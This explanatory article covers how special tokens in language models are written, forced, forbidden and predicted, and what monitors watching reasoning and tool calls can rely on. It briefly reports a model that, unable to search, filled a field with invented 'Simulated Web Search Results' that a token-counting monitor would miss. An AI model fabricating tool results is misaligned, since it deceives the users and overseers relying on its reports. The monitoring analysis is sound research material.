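# Special tokens in language models: how far their emission can be controlled, and what monitors can rely on

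## What special tokens are and who writes them

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A small part of the vocabulary consists of special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved entries with a structural meaning instead of a linguistic one. One opens a message, another closes the model's written reasoning, and another ends the reply. The software around the model stops generation at one token, runs an outside program at another, and hides the text between two others from the user. Monitors, meaning the people, programs or models that watch a model for problems, often depend on the same tokens to tell which parts of the output are reasoning and which are actions. If a token fails to appear, or appears while the model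 carries on as before, both the software and the monitor handle the output incorrectly.

### Tokens, scores and sampling

The model produces one token at a time. At each step it reads everything so far and gives every vocabulary entry a score, which is high when that entry's learned vector lines up with the model's internal representation of the context. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For entry i with score zᵢ,

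pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the developer sets the temperature T. A sampler then picks one entry and appends it to the context, and the next step begins.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support model with four candidate tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A greedy sampler, which always takes the most likely token, looks up the order every time. A sampler that draws in proportion to the probabilities chooses another action in more than a third of runs. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453. Before drawing, many samplers also discard all but the k most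 likely tokens (top-k), or all but the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p).

Special tokens go through this same procedure. The token that ends the reasoning is drawn from the same distribution as a comma, and it can become likely merely because the scores of other tokens fell. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a special token can in principle appear anywhere unless the sampler excludes it. If a token had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing at every step, the probability of seeing it at least once in 10,000 steps would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. Real probabilities vary widely with context, so this is only an illustration, but models do write reasoning of that length.

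Early Mistral models marked the user's instructions with a bracketed abbreviation in ordinary text. The tokenizer (the program that converts text into token numbers) might split this marker into three tokens, and any user could type it. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, the company replaced it with token numbers the model had never seen, added during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. These reserved ids are shorter than the old marker, and in Mistral's design no typed text converts into them. Other tokenizers are less strict. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found tool-call tokens that a common safeguard against typed markers does not cover, because the tokenizers never declare them special.

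### The chat template

A developer stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, but the model needs a single sequence of tokens. The chat template is a small program that converts the list into that sequence and puts special tokens between the messages. It has to separate the developer's instructions, the user's text, the model's earlier reasoning and replies, and tool results.

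Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most open models, stresses above all that a chat model is still a program for continuing a sequence. Only the markers in the sequence give it the structure of a chat. Two models tuned from the same Mistral-7B base use different markers, and either would do drastically worse with the other's. The template usually ends with a generation prompt, the few tokens that open the assistant's message. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

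Formats differ a good deal between model families. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists the exact opening and closing tokens of every role for every model it tests, because each family uses an entirely different sequence for the same role.

### A question about the weather

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, use a special-token format called Harmony. OpenAI's guide lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The model should prioritize conflicting instructions in that order. Assistant messages also carry a channel. The analysis channel holds the model's reasoning, the commentary channel holds most tool requests, and the final channel holds the answer for the user. OpenAI warns developers not to show users the analysis channel, because it did not train that text to the same safety standards.

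Seven special tokens structure the messages. *Start* opens a message, *message* separates its header from its content, and *end* closes it. *Channel* introduces the channel name, and *constrain* introduces the data type of a tool request. *Call* and *return* are stop tokens, at which the serving software ends generation. *Call* follows a request to run a tool, and *return* follows a finished answer.

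Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the developer has given the model a weather function. The table shows the whole exchange, assuming the model answers as soon as it has the function's result.

| Part of the sequence | Special tokens, in order | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| System message: dates, reasoning effort, valid channels | start, message, end | template |
| Developer message: instructions, weather function | start, message, end | template |
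| User's question | start, message, end | template |
| Opening of the assistant's message | start | template |
| Reasoning: the function is needed | channel, message, end | model |
| Request to the function, with "San Francisco" as location | start, channel, constrain, message, call | model |
| Function's result: sunny, 20 degrees | start, channel, message, end | template |
| Opening of the assistant's next message | start | template |
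| Answer to the user | channel, message, return | model |

That makes 26 special tokens, of which the template writes 15 and the model samples 11. Some tokens can come from either one. *Start* has the id 200006 whether the template writes it to open the first assistant message or the model samples it to open another message after closing its reasoning. The two cases can be told apart only by whether the token comes before or after the point where generation began.

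Ordinary tokens also carry much of the meaning. *Channel* marks that a channel name will follow, but the name itself, "analysis" or "final", is an ordinary token. The choice between thinking further and answering therefore happens one step after the special token. Similarly, in a gpt-oss tool request, the function's name appears as plain text in the header, and the model emits *call* only when the arguments are complete. Mistral's format reverses this order. In the calculator example of Mistral AI's *Tool Calling*, the model samples a dedicated tool-call token and then writes the name and arguments. A monitor that waits for the special token would therefore be alerted before a Mistral model writes its request, but only after a gpt-oss model has finished writing one.

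### Think tags

Many other models mark reasoning with an opening and a closing think tag. The weather exchange then needs fewer parts. The assistant's header comes first, followed by the opening tag, the reasoning, the closing tag, a tool-call token with the request, and an end-of-turn token.

Who writes the tags depends on the model and the setting, and differs even between closely related models. In *When enable_thinking=True, why doesn't the chat_template output end with …*, the Hugging Face user sxcasf printed the prompt of a small Qwen3 model with thinking switched on. The prompt ended at the assistant's header, so the model had to write both tags. For the later Qwen3-Thinking-2507, Qwen's documentation describes a template that writes the opening tag to enforce thinking, so the output normally contains only the closing tag. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches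 Us* shows that with thinking switched off, the original Qwen3 template writes both tags with nothing between them. The essay *What Is Reasoning* describes DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek models, which starts the model's turn with the opening tag when thinking is on and with only a closing tag when it is off. Gpt-oss's turn does not start with a prewritten tag, and the model selects its channel itself.

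A prefill consists of tokens that a developer places at the start of the model's turn. For this distinction, these tokens belong with the template's, although they look like the model's in a transcript.

### Two different problems

Questions about whether and when a model will emit a special token, and how likely it was to do so, apply only to sampled tokens. A program inserts template tokens, so the open question for those is what the model does after reading them.

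In gpt-oss, reading and writing tokens use separate parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 entries, an internal vector of 2,880 numbers, and 1.16 billion parameters for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, which is the size of two tables with one vector per vocabulary entry. Each special token therefore has one learned vector for when the model reads it and another for when the model might write it. Some other models use one table for both.

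The two cases also differ in training. Developers often compute the training error only on the assistant's messages, an option in Hugging Face's training library, TRL. *Chat Templates*, part of TRL's documentation, describes corrected templates for several model families that exclude the assistant's header from this calculation, since the model never generates it, and include the end-of-turn token, since the model must learn to produce it. This trains the model to end its turn but not to open one. When a template supplies think tags, they are easy to count as generated by mistake. On Hugging Face's page for the model Qwen3.8-27B, someone has asked the maintainers to exclude the pre-filled thinking block from the part that counts as generated.

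How models read special tokens needs separate experiments. *The Self-Correction Illusion* keeps a passage identical to the byte, changes only the role that wraps it, and measures whether models flag errors in it more often. Any difference then comes from how the model treats the role.

### From template to monitor

The tool request in the weather example passes through six stages, and most of them discard some information. The template converts the conversation to text with markers, and the tokenizer converts that text to a list of numbers. The model returns scores, 201,088 of them at each step for gpt-oss. The sampler reduces these to one number, and the serving software checks whether it is a stop token. Which tokens count as stop tokens depends on the model. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) trains a student model on its own outputs, which are scored by a teacher from another model family.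 It accepts as endings both the tokens listed in a model's tokenizer and those in its generation settings, and does not assume that any other special token ends a reply.

When generation stops, a parser splits the output into fields. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* demonstrates this on a gpt-oss weather request. The parser puts text from the analysis channel into a "thinking" field, turns the commentary message into a tool call with the function's name and the location, and removes the special tokens. Each model family has its own format, so vLLM, a widely used serving program, includes about two dozen family-specific parsers. Without a reasoning parser, vLLM returns the whole output, including the reasoning, as the reply. This is one of several ways parsing can mislead whoever reads the output.

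The information available to a monitor depends on where it connects. A monitor can use the raw token ids and the prompt length to determine whether the model or the template wrote a boundary, and whether a marker was a reserved id or ordinary tokens with the same spelling. It cannot determine either from the parser's fields alone. *Distinguish between thinking and responding during generation*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, recommends searching for the end-of-thinking token only among the newly generated ids, because a user may have typed the same tag or the template may have supplied it. Measuring how close the model came to writing some other token requires the scores, which are no longer available at later stages.

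Stored conversations lose even more of the model's original output. OpenAI instructs developers to replace the final *return* with *end* when they save a reply, and to drop the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given a final answer. Reasoning that leads to a tool call stays in until then. When the user asks another question, the template copies what remains of the model's earlier output into the new prompt. That prompt contains an answer about the weather with no reasoning before it, followed by an *end* that the model didn't sample.

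### Three questions about a token

A developer can easily make the token appear by writing it in a prefill. For example, the developer could start the assistant's message with a commentary header addressed to the weather function and leave only the arguments to the model. Without a prefill, someone who wants to force or prevent the token has to change the scores, restrict the sampler, or train the model differently.

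Anyone who has the model's scores can know the exact probability that the next token will be a special token. Further ahead, the probability depends on tokens that the sampler has not drawn yet. Repeating a run is only of limited help. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed random seed reproduces the output under controlled conditions, but that in a commercial service the mix of requests on the same machine can slightly shift the probabilities before sampling.

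Controlling a special token does not guarantee the behaviour it stands for. The softmax formula does not tie reasoning to the analysis channel or keep it out of the final one. *What Is Reasoning* describes the separation as a learned convention, and training can instil a convention more or less thoroughly. A developer who always forces the end-of-thinking token after 500 tokens of reasoning can predict that token perfectly, but still has to check whether the model stops reasoning there.

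## Forcing, forbidding and predicting a token

A developer who wants a special token can ask for it in the prompt, train the model to write it, raise its score before sampling, or remove every alternative. The same methods can be reversed to prevent the token. Only removing options from the sampler gives a guarantee, and that guarantee is limited to token ids.

### Asking and training

An instruction affects the scores only indirectly, by changing the text the model reads. "Think briefly" may make the end-of-thinking token more likely after a few sentences, but the sampler still allows pages of reasoning. Effort settings have the same weakness. Gpt-oss gets its effort level as a line in the system message, and Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, presumes that OpenAI's newer models work similarly. According to OpenAI, the setting guides how much a model thinks, but the models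 also use fewer tokens on simple tasks. "Low" therefore doesn't mean a fixed number of tokens.

OpenAI's limit on output tokens is firmer, because the server enforces it. The limit covers reasoning and reply together and cuts the output off without adding a closing token. A model that reaches it while still reasoning returns an incomplete response, sometimes with no visible text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when first working with its reasoning models.

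An effort line works only in a model that has learned to follow it. Raschka describes two ways to teach this. In reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, developers can penalize the model for every token and increase the penalty when the prompt asks for low effort. They can also fine-tune the model on example answers of the right length. DeepSeek V4 has a special instruction for maximum effort, which would not have the same effect in an arbitrary model.

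Developers can train the tags with a reward too. For DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, the total reward was

R_total = R_accuracy + R_format

The second term came from a simple rule that checked whether the reasoning was between think tags. Training like this can make a token nearly certain in contexts that resemble the training data, but it can't raise the probability to exactly one, and it sets no bound for unfamiliar contexts.

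### Adding to the score

Logit bias changes a token's score directly ("logit" is the technical name for the score). The developer supplies a token id and a number b between −100 and 100, and the server adds b to that token's score before sampling, as OpenAI's reference documentation explains. At a temperature of 1, the new probability is

p′ᵢ = exp(zᵢ + b) / (exp(zᵢ + b) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢeᵇ / (1 − pᵢ + pᵢeᵇ)

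Dividing the numerator and denominator by the original sum gives the second form, which needs only the old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.02 and a bias of +3, e³ is about 20.1, so the numerator is 0.402 and the denominator is 0.98 + 0.402. The new probability is about 0.29.

| Bias | Token that started at 0.02 | Token that started at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
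| +1 | 0.053 | 0.00003 |
| +3 | 0.29 | 0.0002 |
| +5 | 0.75 | 0.0015 |
| +10 | 0.998 | 0.18 |

The useful range of bias values is narrow and depends on how likely the token already was. In an OpenAI example about a recipe site, the goal was to make the word "microwave" appear more often. A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word, 5 worked, and 10 produced it too often.

A bias applies to token ids, not words. To stop a model from continuing "Once upon a" with "time", OpenAI's example bans two ids, one for the word alone and one for the word with a space in front.

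People who run a model themselves can adjust token scores during generation. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, describes one method that gives words such as "wait" and "hmm" a large negative score, and another that boosts the end-of-thinking token. Customers of hosted models may not have this option. In 2025, Microsoft listed logit bias as unsupported by its hosted reasoning models.

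### Masks and grammars

A mask removes tokens from the choice altogether. It gives every vocabulary entry a value mᵢ of 1 or 0, and the sampler draws from

pᵢ = mᵢ exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A token with a mask value of 0 has a probability of exactly zero, however high its score. For example, masking out only a token that had a probability of 0.02 multiplies every other token's probability by 1/0.98. If the mask leaves only one token, the model must write it.

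In constrained decoding, a program called a grammar engine computes a new mask at every step from a formal description of the allowed output. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) treats each ordinary token as a string of bytes. The token is available if the output so far, with those bytes added, could still become a text that the grammar allows. A stop token is available only once the output is complete.

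Suppose the output must be a JSON object, a common data format, with a single text field for a location. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe an engine that would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The engine converts the JSON description into a grammar with states, such as "start of the object" or "inside the location's text".
2. For a given state, it sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and tokens that depend on the context. A token made of a quotation mark and a closing brace is of the last kind, because it ends the text and then whatever surrounds the text.
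3. At each step, the engine looks up the sorted lists for the current state and checks the context-dependent tokens against everything it has parsed so far.
4. It sets the score of every invalid token to minus infinity.
5. The sampler picks a token, and the engine moves to the state that follows.

The lookup makes this fast. *XGrammar* (2024) introduced the engine's predecessor, which needed under 40 microseconds per token for JSON. The newer version prepares a set of tool descriptions in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for the old one.

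*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that if the engine is exact, any completed output belongs to the grammar. A token limit can still stop the output before it is complete. The guarantee also covers only the rules that the grammar enforces. For example, XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* documents an option that lets fields appear in any order. With that option on, the engine accepts an object that repeats one required field and lacks another.

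*Decode-Time Grammars* also measures how much choice a mask leaves, by summing the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A fixed string leaves zero bits of choice, while an unconstrained step in gpt-oss would leave about 17.6 bits, the logarithm of its vocabulary size. Studies of a model's tendencies should exclude zero-bit steps, because the mask allows only one token there, whatever the model's scores.

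### Describing reasoning and tool calls

Structural tags allow output that a JSON grammar does not, such as reasoning or a tool call between two sentences. In XGrammar's version, the developer describes the output as a tree of parts, and the basic part is a tag with a beginning, content and an end. A reasoning block is a tag that begins and ends with the think markers and contains free text. The developer can cap the free text at, say, 256 tokens, after which the mask allows only the closing marker.

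For tool calls, the model writes freely until its output matches a trigger, which is the opening of a known function call. The engine then applies the grammar for that function's arguments until the call ends, when free text resumes. XGrammar-2 follows dozens of possible triggers at once by combining them into a single automaton that it updates with each new piece of text.

A developer can put a reasoning block first and triggered tool calls after it. One setting requires at least one call, and another stops the output after the first. The options in OpenAI's interface correspond to grammars of this type. With "auto" the call is optional, with "required" it is mandatory, and naming a function fixes which one is called. Requiring a triggered call also rules out any free text before it, so the model can reason first only if the developer has placed a reasoning block ahead of the call.

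### A mask that removed every tool call

A grammar forbids whatever it leaves out, including output the developer wanted. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that an agent had stopped using its tools after they asked it for JSON output. They tested six open-weight models and one closed model on tasks that required outside information. Every model called its tools in every session when no JSON schema was imposed. Adding a schema cut the rate to zero for the open-weight models but left it at 100 percent for the closed model, GPT-5.4-mini.

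The researchers traced the request through the code of SGLang, a serving program. SGLang passed the schema to XGrammar, which turned it into a mask. In the three grammar states the researchers inspected, the mask blocked both the tool-call tag and its first character. An API setting that requires a tool call made no difference. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples also made no difference, because the mask acts after the model has computed its scores.

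Li, Zhang and Lv suspect that the models also tend to prioritize the schema over the tools, and they cite the identical result under vLLM. This is weak evidence because vLLM also enforces schemas with masks. To fix the problem, they sent one request with the tools and no schema, then another with the schema and the tools' results. Tool use returned to 100 percent and the output still fitted the schema, but this required an extra model call. A grammar that allowed either a tool call or the JSON object should also work.

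### What a mask leaves open

Masking a reserved id does not block the same marker spelled in ordinary tokens. A model restricted to JSON could still spell out a tool-call tag inside a text field, because these fields can contain "<", although Li, Zhang and Lv write that no JSON state permits the "<" that opens the tag. The spelled form is usually less likely before masking. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found, mostly in small English-language models, that a string receives significantly more probability as one token than as several. A mask can reverse this because it raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens. If the reserved id had a probability of 0.98 and the first piece of the spelled marker had 0.001, masking the id would raise the piece to 0.05. XGrammar lets developers exclude a marker as a string or as a token id, and blocking both forms may require both exclusions.

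Forcing a tool call doesn't ensure the right behaviour, and neither does injecting an end-of-thinking token or supplying an empty reasoning block. When Li, Dong and colleagues tested Llama models, every constrained tool call fitted its schema, but only 33 to 86 percent were correct. Forbidding a token has the same limitation. In the tool experiment, one model that could not search filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and in some outputs a model wrote that a search was needed but didn't make one. A monitor that counted tool-call tokens would have correctly reported zero searches but missed the invented result.

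A constraint has no effect unless the software between the developer and the sampler applies it. A user of the code editor Cursor recorded its traffic and reported in *BYOK does not send the "reasoning_effort" parameter for GPT-5.6 models* that the editor displayed an effort selector but never sent the chosen value when a custom server address was set. Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), omits the effort setting for the original Grok 4, which doesn't accept it, and converts "minimal" to "low" for several later Grok models. Returning an error is safer, as GPT-6.2 Astra does when a request sets effort to "none", according to OpenAI. Where settings may be dropped or changed without an error, developers can test the whole path with a constraint that no natural answer would satisfy, such as a fixed nonsense string.

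### Estimating rare tokens

The earlier one-in-10,000 example generalizes. An unmasked token with probability p at each of n steps is absent from all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a token has probability p = 0.00001 at every step, the chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 tokens is about 9.5 percent. A constant logit bias of +3, perhaps meant to encourage the token at one particular point, would raise that chance to about 87 percent. Here p is the probability the sampler uses, which a top-k or top-p cutoff may reduce to zero at many steps.

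In reality, p changes at every step. A developer with access to the scores can account for this by masking the token, letting the model write a full reply, and recording the probability pₜ that the token would have had at each step t. The product of the values 1 − pₜ is the chance of avoiding the token along that path. The average of this product over many replies converges on the probability that a reply written without the mask lacks the token. This method can reveal risks too rare to show up in a count.

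Customers of the newest hosted models can't use this method. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. They have to count how often the token occurs instead. If n replies are all clean, meaning that none contains the token, the 95 percent upper bound on p, now the probability per reply, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/n. After 1,000 clean replies, the true rate could still be 0.003, or about 3,000 in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean replies, and the bound holds only for inputs like those in the test.

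Small tests give only a very loose upper bound on the true rate. Li, Zhang and Lv ran five rounds per model and condition, and zero calls in five independent rounds would, by itself, be consistent with a true call rate of up to 45 percent. Their trace of the mask through the code is much stronger evidence than the count.

### Why greedy decoding varies

Even with greedy sampling, the same prompt often produces different replies on shared servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

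The same request can produce slightly different scores because the order of addition depends on the batch size, meaning how many requests the server processes together, and that varies with other users' traffic. The differences are tiny, but they can swap two tokens that are nearly tied, and all later text then builds on a different token. Another common explanation is that parallel processors finish in a random order, but Thinking Machines found that this doesn't apply when a language model runs normally, and that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results.

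The company asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy sampling and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". If the runs were independent, someone who repeated the prompt 100 times would have had a 45 percent chance of never seeing the rarer version. Runs can diverge in the same way when an end-of-thinking token is nearly as probable as a word that continues the reasoning.

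Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. Hosted services can also change without their users doing anything, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes an identifier in each response that shows when the company has altered its configuration. Rounding cannot cause the model to emit a masked token, because the token's score is minus infinity in every batch.

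## How a model ends its reasoning

A reasoning model stops thinking when the sampler draws the end-of-thinking token. This token fits most naturally at the end of a sentence, where it competes with words that start another round of checking. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) found that it was often among the ten most likely tokens after a sentence, but that "wait", "or" and "but" tended to be more likely. If the token had a 5 percent chance at every sentence end, a model would write 20 sentences on average before stopping, even with nothing left to work out. A greedy sampler would never stop while some other token was more likely.

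### The answer often comes first

Liu and Wang cut off a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning after each sentence in turn, appended the end-of-thinking token and recorded the answer. Their convergence ratio is the share of sentences the model needs before its answer stops changing, so an answer that settles at the seventh of ten sentences gives 0.7. The ratios clustered near 0 for simple factual questions, around 0.8 for GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), and near 0.9 for GPQA (graduate-level science) and AIME (harder competition mathematics).

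*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports more redundancy. Across five models, 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. Some of the gap comes from a difference in definitions. If a model finds an answer, abandons it and later returns to it, this paper treats the model as finished when it first finds the answer, while Liu and Wang treat it as finished only when it returns.

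The model's internal activations can also reveal a settled answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read those activations) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stopping the reasoning once the probe reached 95 percent confidence preserved 97 percent of the original performance and used 68 percent fewer tokens. But a settled answer can still be wrong. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially in their wrong answers, and that longer reasoning makes the overconfidence worse.

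A model tends to express doubt after it has reached an answer. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a pair of models to turn a small Qwen3 model's activations into short descriptions and back. About 60 percent of the descriptions from just before a paragraph expressing doubt contained the word "answer", compared with 22.5 percent before an ordinary paragraph. The descriptions captured only about 30 percent of the variation in activations from reasoning text, but a second test didn't depend on them. In 1,000 other traces, the model would already have answered correctly before 42.6 percent of the doubting paragraphs, and in 97 percent of those cases the paragraph left the answer unchanged.

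Even so, many checks begin before the model has the right answer. In one of Vitenko's examples, the model computed an area of 624, then in a sentence starting with "But" detected that the problem gave 288. Steering the model away from doubt lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned the competing words instead, using the negative scores described earlier. On the AMC 2023 competition, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Qwen, produced 30 percent shorter output, and its accuracy rose from 91.25 to 95.5 percent. The ban removed only some of the checking, because models still checked their work using words that weren't banned.

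### What the token's probability reveals

A high probability for the end-of-thinking token is good evidence that the text has reached a stopping point, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will reach one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, separated the two by pruning models, which means setting some of their weights to zero so that they need less compute to run. They gave the pruned copies the original model's successful reasoning and measured the token's probability at the point where the original had stopped.

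With 60 percent of the affected weights removed, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still gave the token a probability of 0.957 on AIME 2025 problems. When it had to write its own reasoning, the same pruned model failed to finish in 16.8 percent of attempts at MATH-500 problems that the original had solved. Of its unfinished MATH-500 traces, 41 percent already contained the correct answer, typically after about 13 percent of the text. The model had fallen into loops, and on AIME 2025 a repetitive paragraph led to another 33 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the original. With 70 percent of the weights removed, the token's probability at the stopping point fell to 0.036.

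Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked at whole paths through the reasoning. Their search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability:

Φ = (1/k) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

Here k is the number of tokens so far, and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a search with four paths reached 92 percent accuracy with an average of 2,213 reasoning tokens, compared with 84 percent and 3,126 tokens for ordinary random sampling. In the search's surviving paths, the end-of-thinking token consistently ranked first when it appeared among the candidates. A variant that ranked paths only by their newest token stopped sooner, after 1,712 tokens, but reached 79 percent accuracy.

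Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop and that ordinary sampling obscures this. "Know" is too strong a word. The random baseline used a temperature of 1 and no cutoff, so part of the gain may come from avoiding unlikely tokens in general. The comparison between the two searches is more informative, because it suggests that the token's probability at a single step is a poor guide unless the path leading to it is also likely.

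### ThinkBrake

An early-exit method decides during generation that the model has reasoned enough. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) estimated how much such a method could gain. They forced the end-of-thinking token at every sentence boundary in a small Qwen3 model's reasoning and picked the best stopping point in hindsight. Average accuracy improved by 8 percent and reasoning tokens fell by 72 percent. No real method can be expected to match these gains, because choosing the stopping point this way requires knowing the correct answer and counts any lucky guess along the way as a success.

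ThinkBrake itself uses only the model's probabilities. At each sentence boundary, it compares the end-of-thinking token e with the most likely other token y*, and ends the reasoning when

log( p(y*) / p(e) ) ≤ τ

For the Qwen3 models, Song and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the reasoning ends when the best continuation is at most 10.5 percent more likely than stopping. For example, if "wait" has a probability of 0.30 and the end-of-thinking token has 0.28, the margin is 0.07 and the method stops the reasoning. If the end-of-thinking token has 0.20 instead, the margin is 0.41 and the model continues.

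A plain difference between the probabilities works much worse than the log margin. When the model is unsure how to continue, the top word might have a probability of 0.05 and the end-of-thinking token 0.001. The difference is only 0.049, which looks like a near tie, but the log margin is 3.9. On GPQA, the difference version reduced the small model's accuracy from 64.1 to 47.0 percent, while the log version reduced it only to 62.6.

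Under greedy decoding, the rule is equivalent to a bonus on the token's score at sentence boundaries. The token wins if

z(e) + τT ≥ z(y*)

At a temperature of 1, this is a logit bias of 0.1. Such a bias would only slightly change how often a random sampler picks the token, whereas ThinkBrake raises a probability of 0.28 to 1.

The savings were modest where accuracy was maintained. Over six mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-32B used 8.2 percent fewer reasoning tokens, with accuracy nearly unchanged (82.4 to 82.6 percent). The small model used 26.5 percent fewer but lost four percentage points of accuracy on average, and fell from 76.2 to 62.8 percent on AIME 2025. Phi-4-Reasoning needed a threshold of 2.5, at which the method stops even if continuing is 12 times as likely. A probability that signals completion in one model can therefore be weak evidence of it in another.

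Liu and Wang tried a stronger boost, which grows with the gap between the highest and average scores. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on factual questions from 35.0 to 38.2 percent. On MATH-500, it halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy from 91 to 68 percent.

Some methods append the end-of-reasoning token provisionally. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists one, EAT, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are after that token and ends the reasoning when the spread stabilizes.

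### Reasoning that never starts

A model can also close its reasoning span without writing anything in it. In early 2025, DeepSeek warned that its R1 models did this for some queries, writing an opening tag, a blank line and a closing tag, and that this could make the answers worse. It recommended forcing every output to begin with the opening tag and a line break.

Prefilling the opening tag and a line break guarantees the tag but not that any reasoning follows it. Guaranteeing reasoning would require masking the closing token for some minimum length. The prefilled line break may still have helped prevent empty reasoning. The empty pattern has two line breaks between the tags, which many tokenizers store as a single token, so prefilling only one break would start the model on a less familiar sequence. The updated R1-0528 no longer needed the forced opening, according to the model card reproduced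 by NVIDIA.

### What happens after a forced ending

Early-exit methods usually rely on the model answering once the software injects the end-of-thinking token. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. The test used 2,087 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond.

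Two existing methods set the exit points. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and exits if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and exits after three matching answers in a row. The software injected the token at these exit points and whenever a model used up its reasoning budget.

In some replies, the model later wrote the end-of-thinking token again. Koh and colleagues define the regeneration rate as

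regeneration rate = (replies with another end-of-thinking token / all replies) × 100%

The average rate of regenerated replies across the five benchmarks ranged from 1.3 percent for Qwen3-14B to 33.9 percent for QwQ-32B, both with DEER. Model size alone can't explain the spread, because the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had rates of 16.3 percent with DEER and 28.4 percent with DynaSoR, at least ten times those of Qwen3-14B. The averages weight each benchmark equally, although AIME has 30 problems and GSM8K has 1,319. When all the questions are pooled, QwQ-32B's rate with DEER is 18.7 percent (391 of 2,087 replies).

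When all four models answered the same questions without early exit, none regenerated the token after ending its reasoning. With early exit, the rate also varied with how much reasoning was removed. For the larger DeepSeek model with DEER on MATH-500, the rate was low when the exit cut less than 20 percent of the reasoning and about 40 percent when it cut 90 to 100 percent.

Regeneration also offset much of the reduction in tokens. DEER cut QwQ-32B's average reasoning by 44 percent, from 4,868 to 2,707 tokens, but the average reply grew from 636 to 2,282 tokens, so the total fell by only 9 percent.

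### Continued reasoning or untidy formatting?

A second closing tag could be an error, with an ordinary answer before and after it. Koh and colleagues checked for this possibility by splitting each affected reply at the last regenerated token and comparing the two parts.

Reply lengths suggest that reasoning continued after the early exit. In 168 affected replies from the larger DeepSeek model, the part before the regenerated token tended to be longer when the exit had removed more reasoning (correlation 0.67). The length of the part after it correlated with the length of the reply the model wrote without early exit (0.71). Harder questions may lengthen everything, which would explain some of both correlations, but not why the first part was so much longer than the second on hard problems. On AIME with DEER, the median was 4,674 tokens before the regenerated token and 463 after it.

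The wording changes at the same point. Those AIME replies had a median of 22 occurrences of "Wait" before the regenerated token and zero after it. This model's median after the token was zero on every benchmark and with both exit methods.

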